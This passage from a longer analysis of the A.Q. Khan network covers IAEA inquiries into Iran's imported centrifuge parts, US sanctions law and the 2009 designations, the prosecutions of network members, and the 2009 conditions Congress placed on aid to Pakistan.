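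That suggestion did not account for the uranium enriched to 36 per cent. Inspectors found nearly all of it in one room at Kalaye and on a balancing machine that had once stood in the workshop. They found more than a trace there, but almost none on the imported parts. IAEA and State Department officials told the Arms Control Association that Soviet-designed research reactors and nuclear submarines had used uranium of this grade, and that it was an unlikely choice for a weapon.

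### What Pakistan supplied for comparison

Pakistan first gave the inspectors information. The IAEA's 2004 reports describe talks with the state that most of the parts had come from. They do not name it, but it was plainly Pakistan. From what Pakistan told them, inspectors concluded that some of the highly enriched particles had probably come from somewhere else. They could not check this without their own samples, so they asked to take swipes from Pakistani centrifuges and parts.

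That took another six months to arrange. In March 2005 Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's head of safeguards, told its board that he had agreed with Pakistan on how to sample some old parts. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* reported that Musharraf said the same month that Pakistan had not decided. It also said that inspectors had already taken samples at several locations in Pakistan, but this was probably a mistake. The IAEA described such sampling in a country where the network had stored parts bound for Iran, which it distinguished from the country that later supplied parts for comparison.

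On 21 May 2005 Pakistan flew centrifuge parts and uranium samples to Vienna and delivered them to the IAEA's main laboratory. An agency spokesman confirmed this to the Los Angeles Times, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). The agency could then take its own swipe samples without sending anyone to Khan Research Laboratories. Goldschmidt (2005) told the agency's board in June that the analysis would take about two months. In August three to five Pakistani specialists went to Vienna to review the data with inspectors, Dawn's *Islamabad, IAEA review findings on uranium* reported.

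In September the IAEA said the results tended, "on balance", to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin. Diplomats had already been more definite. One said the tests had concluded that the traces came from imported equipment, according to the Associated Press's *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (2005). Another said the particles "seem to have come from Pakistan", according to Dawn's *Tests appear to back Iran on N-traces*. The agency's position had changed less than these remarks suggest, since ten months earlier, before it had any Pakistani parts, it had said that the evidence tended to support Iran about much of the contamination.

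Pakistan chose which parts to send. This matters little where particles on a Pakistani part match particles found in Iran, unless Pakistan was faking evidence to help Iran, for which it had no obvious motive. But particles that match nothing in the shipment could still have come from a Pakistani machine whose parts were not sent. The IAEA therefore had weaker grounds for doubting that the 36 per cent uranium came from Pakistan than for finding that most of the highly enriched uranium was foreign.

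In December 2005 the IAEA made a separate check by sampling a centrifuge that another country had received from the network. It reported two months later that the results again supported Iran's account. Samples from a place where the network had stored parts showed no nuclear material. The agency said this could be because the premises had since been renovated and the parts had mostly stayed in their packing. It still could not explain the low-enriched particles or some of the highly enriched ones, and was waiting for more information from a country, probably Pakistan, that had supplied contaminated parts.

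By August 2007 the agency had largely stopped pursuing the matter. The IAEA's published work plan with Iran left only one contamination question open, about particles at a technical university in Tehran, and gave no separate explanation of the 36 per cent uranium. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions persist on Iran's nuclear plans*, the agency set that question aside too in early 2008, because a technician who had tested centrifuge parts might have carried the particles to the university.

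Pakistan, an American partner, had thus supplied evidence that supported Iran's defence against one of Washington's most serious suspicions. But the same evidence confirmed Iran's secret purchases, and Iran had still failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. The results did Pakistan little harm, because Khan had already confessed to selling the technology. They still carried some risk, since particles on used centrifuges can reveal how far Pakistan had enriched its own uranium, which may be why Musharraf hesitated in March.

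### The 1987 offer and the missing years

Inspectors needed records and witnesses to establish who had offered what to Iran, and when, because they could not learn this from centrifuge parts. Pakistan had refused to hand over documents or let the IAEA question Khan. The agency's published findings rely instead on Iranian and Libyan officials, other members of the network, and its own research into purchases. Pakistan may have told the agency more than the reports show, because the agency often does not name the countries that give it information.

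The handwritten offer that Iran showed inspectors in January 2005 covered enrichment and also listed equipment for turning uranium hexafluoride back into metal and casting it. A uranium bomb needs a metal core, while most power reactors do not use metal fuel. Iran said that the sellers had included this equipment on their own initiative and that Iran never received it. Goldschmidt told the agency's board that the page did not make entirely clear what the offer covered, according to Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005).

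Iran did not give the agency a copy of the page until October 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) concluded that the page appeared to date from 1987 but that nobody had identified its author. Khan might have recognised the handwriting. Iran also handed over a February 1987 letter from the head of its atomic energy organisation to the prime minister about buying centrifuge technology, along with the prime minister's endorsement of the purchase. Inspectors never reported receiving a comparable document from Pakistan showing who had approved the sale.

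Inter Press Service argued in a critical analysis that the agency knew more about the offer than it admitted. Inspectors had interviewed Khan's deputy, B.S.A. Tahir, in February 2005, and he had attended the Dubai meeting with the Iranians. This is a fair point, and the agency seems to have overstated its ignorance. But Tahir was recalling a meeting from eighteen years earlier, and he handled the network's money. Khan or a KRL scientist would have been a better witness to which technical papers went to Iran.

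Iran's account of the following years changed as records turned up. It said it had no contact with the network between 1987 and 1993, then 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999. It had dated the first meeting to October 1994, but shipping papers showed that parts began arriving in January of that year. Iran then said an official's passport recorded earlier trips, in August and December 1993. A former official remembered two deliveries, in March 1994 and July 1996, while the shipping papers showed four in 1994 and 1995. The shipping papers gave no details of the contents.

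Inspectors also wanted to know why the network had supplied the P-1 drawings a second time. The duplicate set could have been an ordinary part of a new sale, or the first set could have gone to a separate programme that Iran was hiding. KRL's records could have shown when drawings and machines left the laboratory, but they would not have covered everything, because the network had originally gathered much of the equipment for Libya. The agency eventually accepted Iran's account of the deliveries because it matched what members of the network said, but it could not confirm Iran's claim that the network had made the first approach in 1993.

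### The advanced centrifuge drawings

In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full picture of its nuclear activities, but left out the P-2 centrifuge. It admitted having the P-2 drawings only in January 2004. Iran said it had not used them from about 1995 until 2002 because it lacked staff and was struggling with the P-1. It then hired a private contractor, who said he first saw the drawings in early 2002. He decided that Iran could not make the steel cylinders in the design, so he built seven shorter rotors from carbon composite.

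The agency's centrifuge experts doubted that he could have done this so quickly starting from nothing. His speed would have been easier to explain if Iran had worked on the P-2 in the 1990s or had received a sample machine to copy. He had also asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2s, far more than a small research project needed. He said he had hinted at even larger orders to get a better price.

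Pakistan could have helped by showing inspectors what P-2 machines KRL had made and where they had gone. Instead, as Albright told Congress, Pakistan offered only a denial, which may have been true. The IAEA had information suggesting that P-2 parts had reached Iran after 1995, but had been unable to confirm it by November 2007. The contractor's logbooks and progress reports supported his account of his own work, but they could not show what anyone else had done before 2002.

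### The document on uranium metal

The 15-page document that the agency disclosed in November 2005 described how to turn uranium hexafluoride into uranium metal and cast the metal into hemispheres. A European diplomat called it a "cookbook", according to Dawn's *Iran cedes document to IAEA*. But it lacked the dimensions needed to machine the pieces, and Iran's few simple attempts at casting did not appear to follow its procedures. Iran said the network had sent the document without being asked.

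Iran let inspectors read and seal the document, which contained instructions for making bomb parts, in January 2006 but withheld a copy until November 2007. The agency then sent it to Pakistan and publicly named Pakistan as the "purported country of origin". By May 2008, Inter Press Service noted, Pakistan had confirmed that "an identical document exists in Pakistan". This is the most damaging thing Pakistan is known to have told the inspectors about itself, because it linked the instructions found in Iran to a copy in Pakistan. But the agency did not report any explanation of who had taken the document out of Pakistan or what else had gone with it, and it still considered the matter unresolved.

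Pakistan was willing to provide evidence that helped Iran, such as the centrifuge parts, and evidence that incriminated it, such as the document, but it was much less willing to explain how either had left Pakistan. One innocent explanation is that old parts are easier to hand over than a secret laboratory's twenty-year-old records, and those records may not have existed. But if records were missing, inspectors had more reason to question Khan, whom Pakistan was holding under guard in Islamabad.

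The missing explanation became more important in November 2011, when the IAEA disclosed that a member of the network had told it in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. The agency feared this information was more advanced than the design found in Libya. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to making a bomb before the end of 2003. It found no work it could trace directly to the metal document or to a weapon design from the network. The agency's board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work that month, without establishing exactly which designs Iran had received.

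The old contamination came up again in 2020, when the IAEA reported that some uranium particles from Turquzabad, an undeclared site near Tehran, resembled those found earlier on imported centrifuge parts. In May 2025 the agency was still asking what had happened to nuclear material once stored there, but the 1987 offer, the P-2 drawings and the metal document were no longer among its main open questions. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, the agency's most urgent task was to account for the highly enriched uranium that Iran had since made itself.

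## Why sanctions fell on people and firms but not on the Pakistani state

In January 2009, eight days before President Bush left office, the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies for their part in the Khan network, but not on Pakistan. American law gave the government separate powers to sanction states and to sanction people or companies, and each required a different finding. The penalties for a state were far heavier, and one finding about Pakistan would have left Bush unable to protect its aid without going back to Congress.

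### The laws that reach states

Section 101 of the Arms Export Control Act is the later form of the 1976 law that Carter applied to Pakistan. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, it stops most American economic and military aid to "any country which the President determines delivers nuclear enrichment equipment, materials, or technology" to another country, or receives them, since August 1977. Khan's secret sales did not qualify for the law's exemption, which requires that the two countries agree beforehand to put the goods under international management, where available, and that the recipient accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities.

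Section 101 does not require the supplying government to have known about the delivery or approved it. But the president has to determine that a country made the delivery, and the section does not set a deadline for that decision or require the president to investigate.

Section 102(b) requires the president to impose sanctions if he determines that a country has given a nuclear device to a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers. The same applies to parts of a device or unpublished design information, if he judges them important to making one and the supplying country knew that the recipient wanted them for that purpose. Besides cutting aid, the sanctions end arms sales, military financing and government credit, bar American banks from most lending to the government, restrict exports, and require the United States to oppose loans from international lenders. The president cannot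 delegate the determination.

Section 102 counts only parts of the explosive device as components, so centrifuges fall under section 101. The network's sales therefore raised two legal questions: whether Pakistan had delivered enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and whether it had knowingly given Libya the weapon documents.

Neither provision explains when an individual's exports count as his country's. Another part of section 102, which covers illegal exports from the United States, treats an export by anyone acting on a country's behalf or in its interests as the country's own (U.S. Code). A lawyer could argue that Congress left this rule out of section 101 because it did not want private exports to count. Like the international rules on attribution, this argument would help Pakistan much more with parts ordered from Malaysia than with machines from KRL.

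### The laws that reach persons

Four other measures let Washington punish members of the network without deciding what any government had done. The State Department summarised them for Pakistan in *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), a secret cable to the embassy in Islamabad that later leaked.

| Measure | What the government has to find | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | Since 30 June 1994, the person knowingly and materially helped someone to acquire a bomb, or bomb material outside inspection, by exporting nuclear goods or technology | No American government purchases from the person, for at least a year |
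| Export-Import Bank Act | Since 23 September 1996, the person knowingly helped a state without nuclear weapons to acquire either | No export credit or guarantees from the bank for sales to the person |
| Executive Order 12938 | A foreign person materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or risked doing so | No government purchases, aid or imports |
| Executive Order 13382 | Much the same | A freeze on property under American jurisdiction |

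The two acts require the government to impose the penalty once it has made the finding, while the two orders authorize it to act. The dates in the acts exclude Khan's first sales to Iran, for which the evidence of official approval is strongest, but Section 101 does reach back that far.

### Whether the 2001 waiver covered later discoveries

Section 101 has its own exception, which lets the president continue aid if he certifies to Congress that stopping it would seriously damage vital American interests, and that he has "reliable assurances" that the country in question will not develop nuclear weapons or help others to. Squassoni took this to mean assurances from the recipient, North Korea, but the more natural reading is that they must come from the country whose aid is at stake. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons and was building more, so a president could hardly have certified that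 honestly.

In 1999, Congress let the president waive any sanction in sections 101 and 102 of the Arms Export Control Act for India and Pakistan, with no time limit, under section 9001 of that year's defence spending law. President Bush used this power on 22 September 2001, largely because of Pakistan's cooperation after the September 11 attacks, according to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*.

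The White House's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001) covers "any sanction contained in section 101 or 102" that earlier waivers had left in place, without limiting the waiver to known conduct or to any period. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal analysis updated two weeks later, also concluded that Bush had waived whatever remained of the two sections. A fact sheet issued that month, the State Department's *Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), described the enrichment sanction only as a penalty on countries that receive the technology. Officials were evidently thinking of Pakistan's purchases rather than any sales it might have made, but the fact sheet could not narrow the president's order.

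The waiver therefore probably covered the centrifuge sales, although they came to light later. Even if Bush had found that Pakistan delivered centrifuges to Iran, the finding would not have stopped American aid to Pakistan. This reading was open to dispute, because Squassoni's 2003 analysis for Congress treated section 101 as still able to cut off that aid.

Libya, however, received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002, after Bush had signed the waiver. Under section 9001, the waiver lapses if Pakistan tests another nuclear device or does anything that would require the president to report to Congress under section 102(b). If Bush had determined that Pakistan knowingly supplied the documents, the waiver would have ended, and all the nuclear sanctions of the 1990s "would go back into effect", as the State Department told its embassy.

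Bush could have set aside the new penalty for the design transfer by certifying that it would harm vital American interests. On the face of the law, though, that certificate would not have revived the waiver of the sanctions for Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, and section 9001 would have barred him from issuing another waiver. Those sanctions would have returned, and the Congressional Research Service had found no provision in section 102(b) for lifting them without new legislation. A finding about the weapon documents would therefore have left Congress to decide on aid and arms for Pakistan.

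### The 2003 penalty on Khan's laboratory

On 24 March 2003 the State Department penalised KRL for two years under Executive Order 12938 and sanctioned the North Korean firm Changgwang Sinyong under the missile sanctions law. In *U.S. Imposes Penalties on N. Korean, Pakistani Entities*, Reeker (2003), the department's deputy spokesman, said the penalties concerned only Changgwang Sinyong's transfer of missile technology to KRL. He was correcting people who had taken the penalty on KRL for a response to the centrifuge reports. On the possible nuclear trade with North Korea, he repeated what the department had told Congress on 12 March, that it had carefully reviewed the facts and that they "do not warrant the imposition of sanctions under applicable U.S. laws".

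The penalty did Pakistan almost no harm. A State Department official told Dawn that it applied only to KRL, "which does not buy anything from the United States", and that military sales and economic aid would continue.

In its 12 March letter to Congress, the department did not explain what was missing from the case for sanctions. The evidence might not have shown that any centrifuges had moved, or that Pakistan rather than Khan had sent them. Or the lawyers might have concluded that the 2001 waiver left nothing to impose. The department wrote the letter months before the Iranian inspections and the *BBC China* seizure exposed the network, but the CIA had already told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant, and intelligence officials had told reporters that Pakistan had helped.

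The White House had hinted at another reason. In October 2002 a reporter asked its spokesman, Ari Fleischer, whether countries that had helped North Korea's enrichment programme risked losing American aid. He replied that many things people might have done before 11 September 2001 had changed, because that day "changed the world". Squassoni thought he was implying that Washington might forgive past proliferation by countries that now helped it fight terrorism.

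Two months later, the United States was more open about its treatment of Yemen, which had received Scud missiles from North Korea. It waived the sanctions on Yemen, and Boucher said publicly that it did so because of Yemen's commitments and its support for the war on terrorism. The administration could have handled Pakistan's enrichment trade the same way, by acknowledging that the law applied and then waiving the sanctions. Instead, it said that the facts did not justify sanctions.

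### The sanctions of 12 January 2009

The announcement, the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), described a network that had let its customers skip the slow early stages of a weapons programme. It credited eight governments, including Pakistan's, with working closely with Washington to close it down. The department had made most of the findings three days earlier. The list covered people from seven countries:

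| Who | Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | Export-Import Bank Act | Order 12938 | Order 13382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan and Muhammad Farooq (Pakistan); B.S.A. Tahir (Sri Lanka); Peter and Paul Griffin (Britain); Selim Alguadis and Kursad Zafer Cire (Turkey) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gotthard Lerch and Gerhard Wisser (Germany); Daniel Geiges (Switzerland) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muhammad Nasim ud Din (Pakistan); Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain and Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban (Malaysia) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
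| EKA Elektronik and ETI Elektroteknik (Turkish companies) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tradefin Engineering (South African company) | No | No | Yes | No |

The department declined to explain the differences. One of them probably follows from the wording of the acts. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act requires an export, while the Export-Import Bank Act covers any knowing help. Lerch, Wisser and Geiges were involved in building a piping system for Libya's enrichment plant. South African police found it in shipping containers at Tradefin's workshop near Johannesburg, where it was built, in 2004, before it could be exported.

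The bans on purchases, aid and imports under Order 12938 ran for two years, according to the legal notice, the State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009). These penalties were unlikely to affect Khan, who was under guard in Islamabad and had no known business in the United States. Officials expected reporters to call the sanctions toothless. In a second leaked cable, the State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), they told embassies to answer that the measures signalled opposition, exposed those involved and might deter others, and that the asset freeze would help prevent future deals. But they acknowledged in the same cable that the sanctions did not respond to any recent activity. Judicial Watch's *Malaysian Mystery*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Washington later lifted its sanctions on Tahir.

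The State Department imposed the sanctions almost five years after Khan's confession. Its prepared answer for the delay was that the case was complex, that information kept arriving as other countries finished their investigations, and that it wanted to sanction the group together. This is plausible for Lerch, Wisser and Geiges, whom foreign courts convicted in 2007 and 2008, but it poorly explains the delay for Khan, who had confessed on television, or Tahir, whom Bush publicly identified a week later. The department could have sanctioned those two in 2004 and added the others as evidence came in. Waiting also spared Musharraf embarrassment, since he had resigned in August 2008. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions* reports that these sanctions were among the last of nearly 300 that the Bush administration imposed over weapons and missile proliferation,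 so the administration was hardly reluctant to use such penalties in general.

The cable instructed all American posts to "emphasize that no sanctions were imposed on governments". The embassy in Islamabad was also to warn the foreign ministry and the military body in charge of the nuclear arsenal a few hours before the announcement, praise Pakistan's work against the network, and give an assurance that the government itself was not a target.

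Diplomats also had to warn Pakistan that it could face much more severe penalties if information emerged that its government had been involved in Khan's transfer of weapon designs to Libya. The State Department had "examined carefully" the transfer, and had not recommended state sanctions because it concluded that the government "was not involved". The diplomats were to explain the section 9001 conditions so that Pakistan would understand that such penalties meant losing the 2001 waiver.

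The list left out KRL, the Tinner family, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos and the network's companies in the United Arab Emirates. The cable to all posts gave officials answers to expected questions about each. They were to say that the department had not sanctioned companies that no longer operated, which may explain why some of the Dubai front companies were missing. If asked about KRL, they were to say that they could not comment on individual decisions. They were to answer "We have no comment" if asked whether the Tinners had escaped sanctions because they spied for the United States.

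The most revealing omission is KRL. In 2003 the department had penalised the laboratory under Order 12938 without sanctioning Pakistan, so it could punish KRL separately from the government. The department could argue that KRL had been under new management since 2001. But a nuclear penalty on KRL would have meant finding that a Pakistani state body had helped to spread centrifuges, which is close to the finding that section 101 requires.

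### Prosecutions and sentences

The January announcement also said that many of Khan's associates were in custody, facing prosecution or already convicted. This was true, but the outcomes were lenient for people who had helped sell the means of making nuclear weapons.

| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | Convicted in 2005 of illegal exports to Pakistan: one year in prison, eight months of it suspended |
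| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | Pleaded guilty in 2007: 18 years, suspended, with three years of correctional supervision |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | Pleaded guilty in 2008: 13 years, suspended |
| South Africa | Johan Meyer, owner of Tradefin | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2004 and he became a state witness |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | First trial collapsed in 2006; convicted in 2008 after a plea agreement: five and a half years, with credit for time in custody |
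| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | Held without trial from 2004 to 2008, then released |
| Switzerland | Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Convicted in 2012 after a plea agreement: 50 months, 41 months, and two years suspended |
| Pakistan | Mohammed Farooq and other KRL staff | Released without trial |

Urs Tinner and Tahir were each locked up for about four years without having been sentenced. Malaysia held Tahir in preventive detention under its internal security law. A Swiss court eventually sentenced Urs and Marco Tinner to no more time than they had already spent in custody awaiting trial, so neither went back to prison.

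The cases had common weaknesses. The evidence was spread across several countries, much of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses, and some of the best information belonged to intelligence agencies that did not want it in court. The court in Mannheim stopped Lerch's first trial because prosecutors had not given the defence all the relevant material. Plea agreements avoided a full public trial, so no court fully examined how the goods and drawings had left Pakistan.

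This record weakens the idea that Washington could leave punishment to others. It also supports Pakistan's complaint about the European suppliers, although several of them did appear before a judge, unlike Khan's colleagues at KRL.

### The destroyed Swiss files

Swiss investigators had seized a large collection of paper and computer files from the Tinners, including centrifuge drawings and nuclear weapon designs. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed while Urs and Marco were still in custody awaiting trial. It had also refused to let prosecutors pursue the family's suspected work for a foreign intelligence service. President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction in May 2008, saying the government had acted to keep the weapon designs from reaching terrorists or other states.

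That was a legitimate concern, since electronic designs are easy to copy and many people handle a criminal case file. But it does not justify destroying business records and correspondence along with the designs. In January 2009, a Swiss parliamentary oversight committee called destroying everything disproportionate. Andreas Müller, the magistrate investigating the family, complained in 2010 that the government had interfered massively in the case by destroying almost all the evidence. He still recommended charges. Copies of some of the documents had turned up in other official archives.

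American officials had their own reasons to welcome the loss of the files, which might have exposed the CIA's dealings with the family. The cable to all posts again prescribed "We have no comment" as the answer if journalists asked whether the United States had requested the destruction.

The destruction also mattered for state sanctions, which depended on who had let weapon designs out of Pakistan. The Tinners' computers held designs that had come through the network. Dates, file histories and accompanying letters might have helped show how those designs had travelled, but would not necessarily have led back to a Pakistani official.

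### Weak evidence or an avoided finding

The claim that the evidence was legally insufficient is most convincing for the weapon documents. Section 102(b) required Bush to find that Pakistan itself had made the transfer and had known its purpose. The evidence of official complicity is weakest for Libya, and Khan's middlemen may have copied the drawings from his flat in Dubai. Based on the public evidence, the department's lawyers had good reason to advise against making that finding.

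American officials had less basis for the certainty they expressed in private. The department told Pakistan that it had "concluded" the government was not involved. In the answer it prepared for journalists, it said only that Pakistan had denied any part in the network and that the United States had "no information to refute this". That lack of information did not establish that the denial was true, especially when nobody from Washington is known to have questioned Khan.

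Even the weaker statement, that officials had no information against Pakistan's denial, is doubtful beyond Libya. Khan had accused senior officers in his written confession, and Pakistan's intelligence service had reportedly told Western agencies that a prime minister's adviser directed the help to Iran. Officials might have disbelieved both accounts, but if the accounts had reached them, the statement was inaccurate.

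The evidence on enrichment was stronger, and the law was less demanding. Bolton's test was whether the "top levels" of government had approved the sales, but Section 101 does not require that. KRL was a state laboratory, its director had sent its machines abroad, and by 2006 Musharraf had acknowledged that centrifuges went to North Korea. This was enough for a U.S. president to find that Pakistan had delivered enrichment technology, if he wanted to.

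The administration could reply that "country" means a government acting through its leaders, and that cutting off a nation's aid because of one official's crimes would be absurd. That reading of the section is reasonable, but not the only one. Squassoni thought the administration might not have sought sanctions because Pakistan insisted that individuals had acted alone. She also pointed out that proof that centrifuges had been traded for missiles would "clearly implicate the Pakistani military and government". Musharraf's claim that Pakistan had paid North Korea money for the missiles therefore mattered in American law as well as for his own reputation.

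If the 2001 waiver covered the centrifuge sales, a finding under section 101 would have had no immediate effect on aid, so fear of an automatic cut-off is a less plausible explanation for the administration's reluctance. The reasons were more likely political. An official finding against Pakistan would have embarrassed Musharraf, given members of Congress an argument against the aid package, and raised the question of whether the state that delivered the centrifuges had also supplied the bomb design.

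If reporters asked in 2009 why the department had sanctioned no countries, officials were to say that the laws it was using "do not target countries". This was correct but incomplete, because the department had chosen those laws and was telling Pakistan in private that others did target countries.

On the public evidence, Washington could have made a finding about enrichment but avoided it, and it had a defensible case for making none about the weapon design. But its judgement about the design rested partly on an inquiry that Pakistan controlled. The warning delivered in Islamabad gave Pakistan another reason to keep control of that inquiry, because the country could now lose its American aid and arms if credible proof emerged that an official had helped Khan supply Libya with a bomb design.

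## Congress's attempts to tie aid to cooperation on the network

Under the sanctions laws, Pakistan kept its aid unless the president made a finding against it. Congress could reverse that default by withholding aid until the administration certified that Pakistan was helping to dismantle the Khan network. Members repeatedly proposed such conditions after Khan's confession, but Congress did not enact one until October 2009, and that one did not require Pakistan to let Americans question Khan.

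### Reports instead of conditions, 2004–2007

President Bush's five-year, $3 billion package for Pakistan averaged $600 million a year, about what Pakistan had received annually in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress endorsed and funded the package only for fiscal year 2005, which began in October 2004, so it could attach conditions later. Congress worried that Pakistan was not doing enough to help eliminate the network, but in 2004 it only revised a reporting requirement in the Foreign Assistance Act, and the aid did not depend on what the administration reported.

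The administration asked for $698 million in military and economic aid to Pakistan for fiscal 2006. Some members of Congress introduced bills in 2005 to make aid depend on Pakistan cooperating more over Khan's network and ending other activities that undermined American nonproliferation efforts. None became law, and Ackerman's similar amendment failed in committee the same year.

One proposal from these years, described in Dawn, would have required the president to report on whether countries were "fully cooperating" against nuclear networks, taking into account whether the United States had asked for and received direct access to suspects. Dawn thought this could force Pakistan to surrender Khan, and a Pakistani brigadier called the proposed law "another Pressler in the making", after the 1985 amendment. That was an exaggeration, at least for this clause, which required a report and did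 not cut off aid. But the clause would have been awkward for Washington too, because officials would have had to tell Congress whether they had ever asked to see Khan.

In 2007 Congress passed a law to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Its section on Pakistan tied military aid to Pakistan's action against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. On proliferation, it only expressed the opinion that the United States should work with Pakistan to stop it. Congress's main worry had moved to the tribal areas on the Afghan border. The *Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009* later noted that the 2007 law had also called for a comprehensive strategy for those areas.

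### The House and Senate drafts of 2009

Khan's release from house arrest in February 2009 revived the question of access to him. On 12 March, Jane Harman, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would give Pakistan future military aid only if it made Khan available for questioning and monitored his activities. Harman (2009), in *Introductory Statement on H.R. 1463*, called him "a loose nuke scientist" and argued that the bill gave Pakistan's new elected government a way to do the right thing.

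Congress was then preparing to triple economic aid to Pakistan, to $1.5 billion a year. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 111-33* proposed spending $7.5 billion over five years, mostly on schools, roads, clinics and other projects that ordinary Pakistanis would notice. The increase gave Congress more to bargain with, but its sponsors wanted to show Pakistanis that America cared about more than its own security, and a public demand for Khan, a national hero in Pakistan, would have undermined that message.

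In the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 May, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, proposed an amendment that named Khan. He said that if the United States was going to provide this kind of money, it should at least be able to question Khan directly. The chairman, Howard Berman, replied that naming Khan would damage the partnership and trust that Congress was trying to build. *Pakistan Aid Bill Clears House Committee* (Robinson, 2009) reports that, as a compromise, McCaul withdrew his amendment and Berman agreed to require direct access to "Pakistani nationals" and to note in the bill's accompanying record that this meant Khan.

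McCaul's office celebrated with a press release, *McCaul Amendment Gives U.S. Direct Access to Pakistani Nuclear Intelligence* (2009). This was premature, because the bill still had to pass both chambers. Defence Secretary Robert Gates and Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen had already expressed concern about how many conditions it contained. In the House debate, Harman said the access language "must become law" and disagreed with members of both chambers who thought it too restrictive.

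The House text appears in the Congressional Record's *Pakistan Enduring Assistance and Cooperation Enhancement Act of 2009*. Two weeks later the Senate passed its own bill, which had no condition about the nuclear network.

| | House bill, 11 June | Senate bill, 24 June | Section 203 as enacted, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear condition | Cooperation against supplier networks, "including, as necessary, providing direct access" to Pakistanis involved | None | Cooperation, "such as" relevant information from these people "or" direct access to them |
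| What stops without a certificate | Military aid | Military aid and, from fiscal 2012, new sales of major weapons | Military aid and, from fiscal 2012, new sales of major weapons |
| Published reasons for certifying | Yes, in unclassified form | No; an annual progress report, classified if necessary | No |
| Outside check on the certificate | Congress's auditors review it within 120 days | None | Congress's auditors review it |
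| Waiver | If "important" to national security, with 15 days' notice | Same test and notice | Same test, with 7 days' notice |

The final wording was weaker than the House's but stronger than the Senate's, which had not mentioned the network. Unlike the House bill, it applied the nuclear condition to arms sales as well as aid. The negotiators kept the House's outside check. Section 302 of the act required Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to analyse the certificate independently, and the GAO reported in July 2011 on the certificate of that March. But the negotiators dropped the House's requirement that the president explain in public why he thought Pakistan was cooperating, and section 203 required the secretary of state only to certify that it was.

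### What section 203 required

The nuclear condition, still printed in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of state to certify that Pakistan "is continuing to cooperate" in dismantling supplier networks, "such as providing relevant information from or direct access to Pakistani nationals". The word "or" made access one of two options, and "such as" meant that Pakistan might satisfy the condition without either. Pakistan had been passing on Khan's answers through its own officials since 2004. If it continued, the secretary could truthfully certify that it was providing relevant information.

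The word "continuing" also favoured Pakistan, because it implied that Pakistan was already cooperating and need only keep doing so. The section set no minimum amount of information and did not require any of it to be new or true. The House's wording also left a loophole, since "as necessary" let the president decide whether access was needed, and in 2004 American officials had said it was not. But a president who certified under the House bill would have had to defend that judgement in writing.

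Nuclear cooperation was one of three tests. The secretary also had to certify that Pakistan was making significant efforts against terrorist groups, including by ending any army or intelligence support for them, and that its security forces were not subverting politics or the courts. Pakistan had to pass all three, so the lack of a certification did not by itself show which test Pakistan had failed.

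Security-related assistance depended on the certificate. The $1.5 billion a year in economic aid did not, although half of it needed a separate finding that the aid was making reasonable progress. The act defined security-related assistance as mainly grants for buying American arms. The House bill had set these grants at a minimum of $300 million for fiscal 2010. The definition excluded money from the American defence budget and a special fund for Pakistan's counterinsurgency forces. It therefore left out Coalition Support Funds, the Pentagon's reimbursements to Pakistan for military operations that supported the war in Afghanistan.

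These exclusions mattered because, Congress found, the United States had given Pakistan more than $15 billion since 2001, including over $10 billion in security-related aid and direct payments. Bush's $3 billion package was a small part of the total.

### The Pakistani army's protest

Congress passed the bill at the end of September. On 7 October Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, met his corps commanders, and the army issued an unusually detailed public statement. The commanders expressed "serious concern regarding clauses impacting on national security". Kayani said Pakistan was a sovereign state with the right to respond to threats in its own interests. According to Dawn, the army also asked the government to form a national response through parliamentary debate.

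The generals' statement did not list the clauses they objected to. RFE/RL pointed to one on access to Pakistani nationals, which it read as a reference to Khan, and another requiring an assessment of how well civilians controlled the army. CBS News thought both kinds of provision had offended the generals. The clause on civilian control probably offended them at least as much as the one on access, because it concerned their own power and came from a foreign legislature that openly favoured their civilian rivals. MEMRI (2009) noted that Pakistanis saw the protest partly as a rebuff to those civilians. Rediff reported that Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani, whose government wanted the money, answered that the bill was "not a contract" and its clauses were "not binding" on Pakistan.

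Gilani was legally right, because Congress was restricting American spending and could not give Pakistan orders. President Obama signed the act on 15 October with the wording unchanged.

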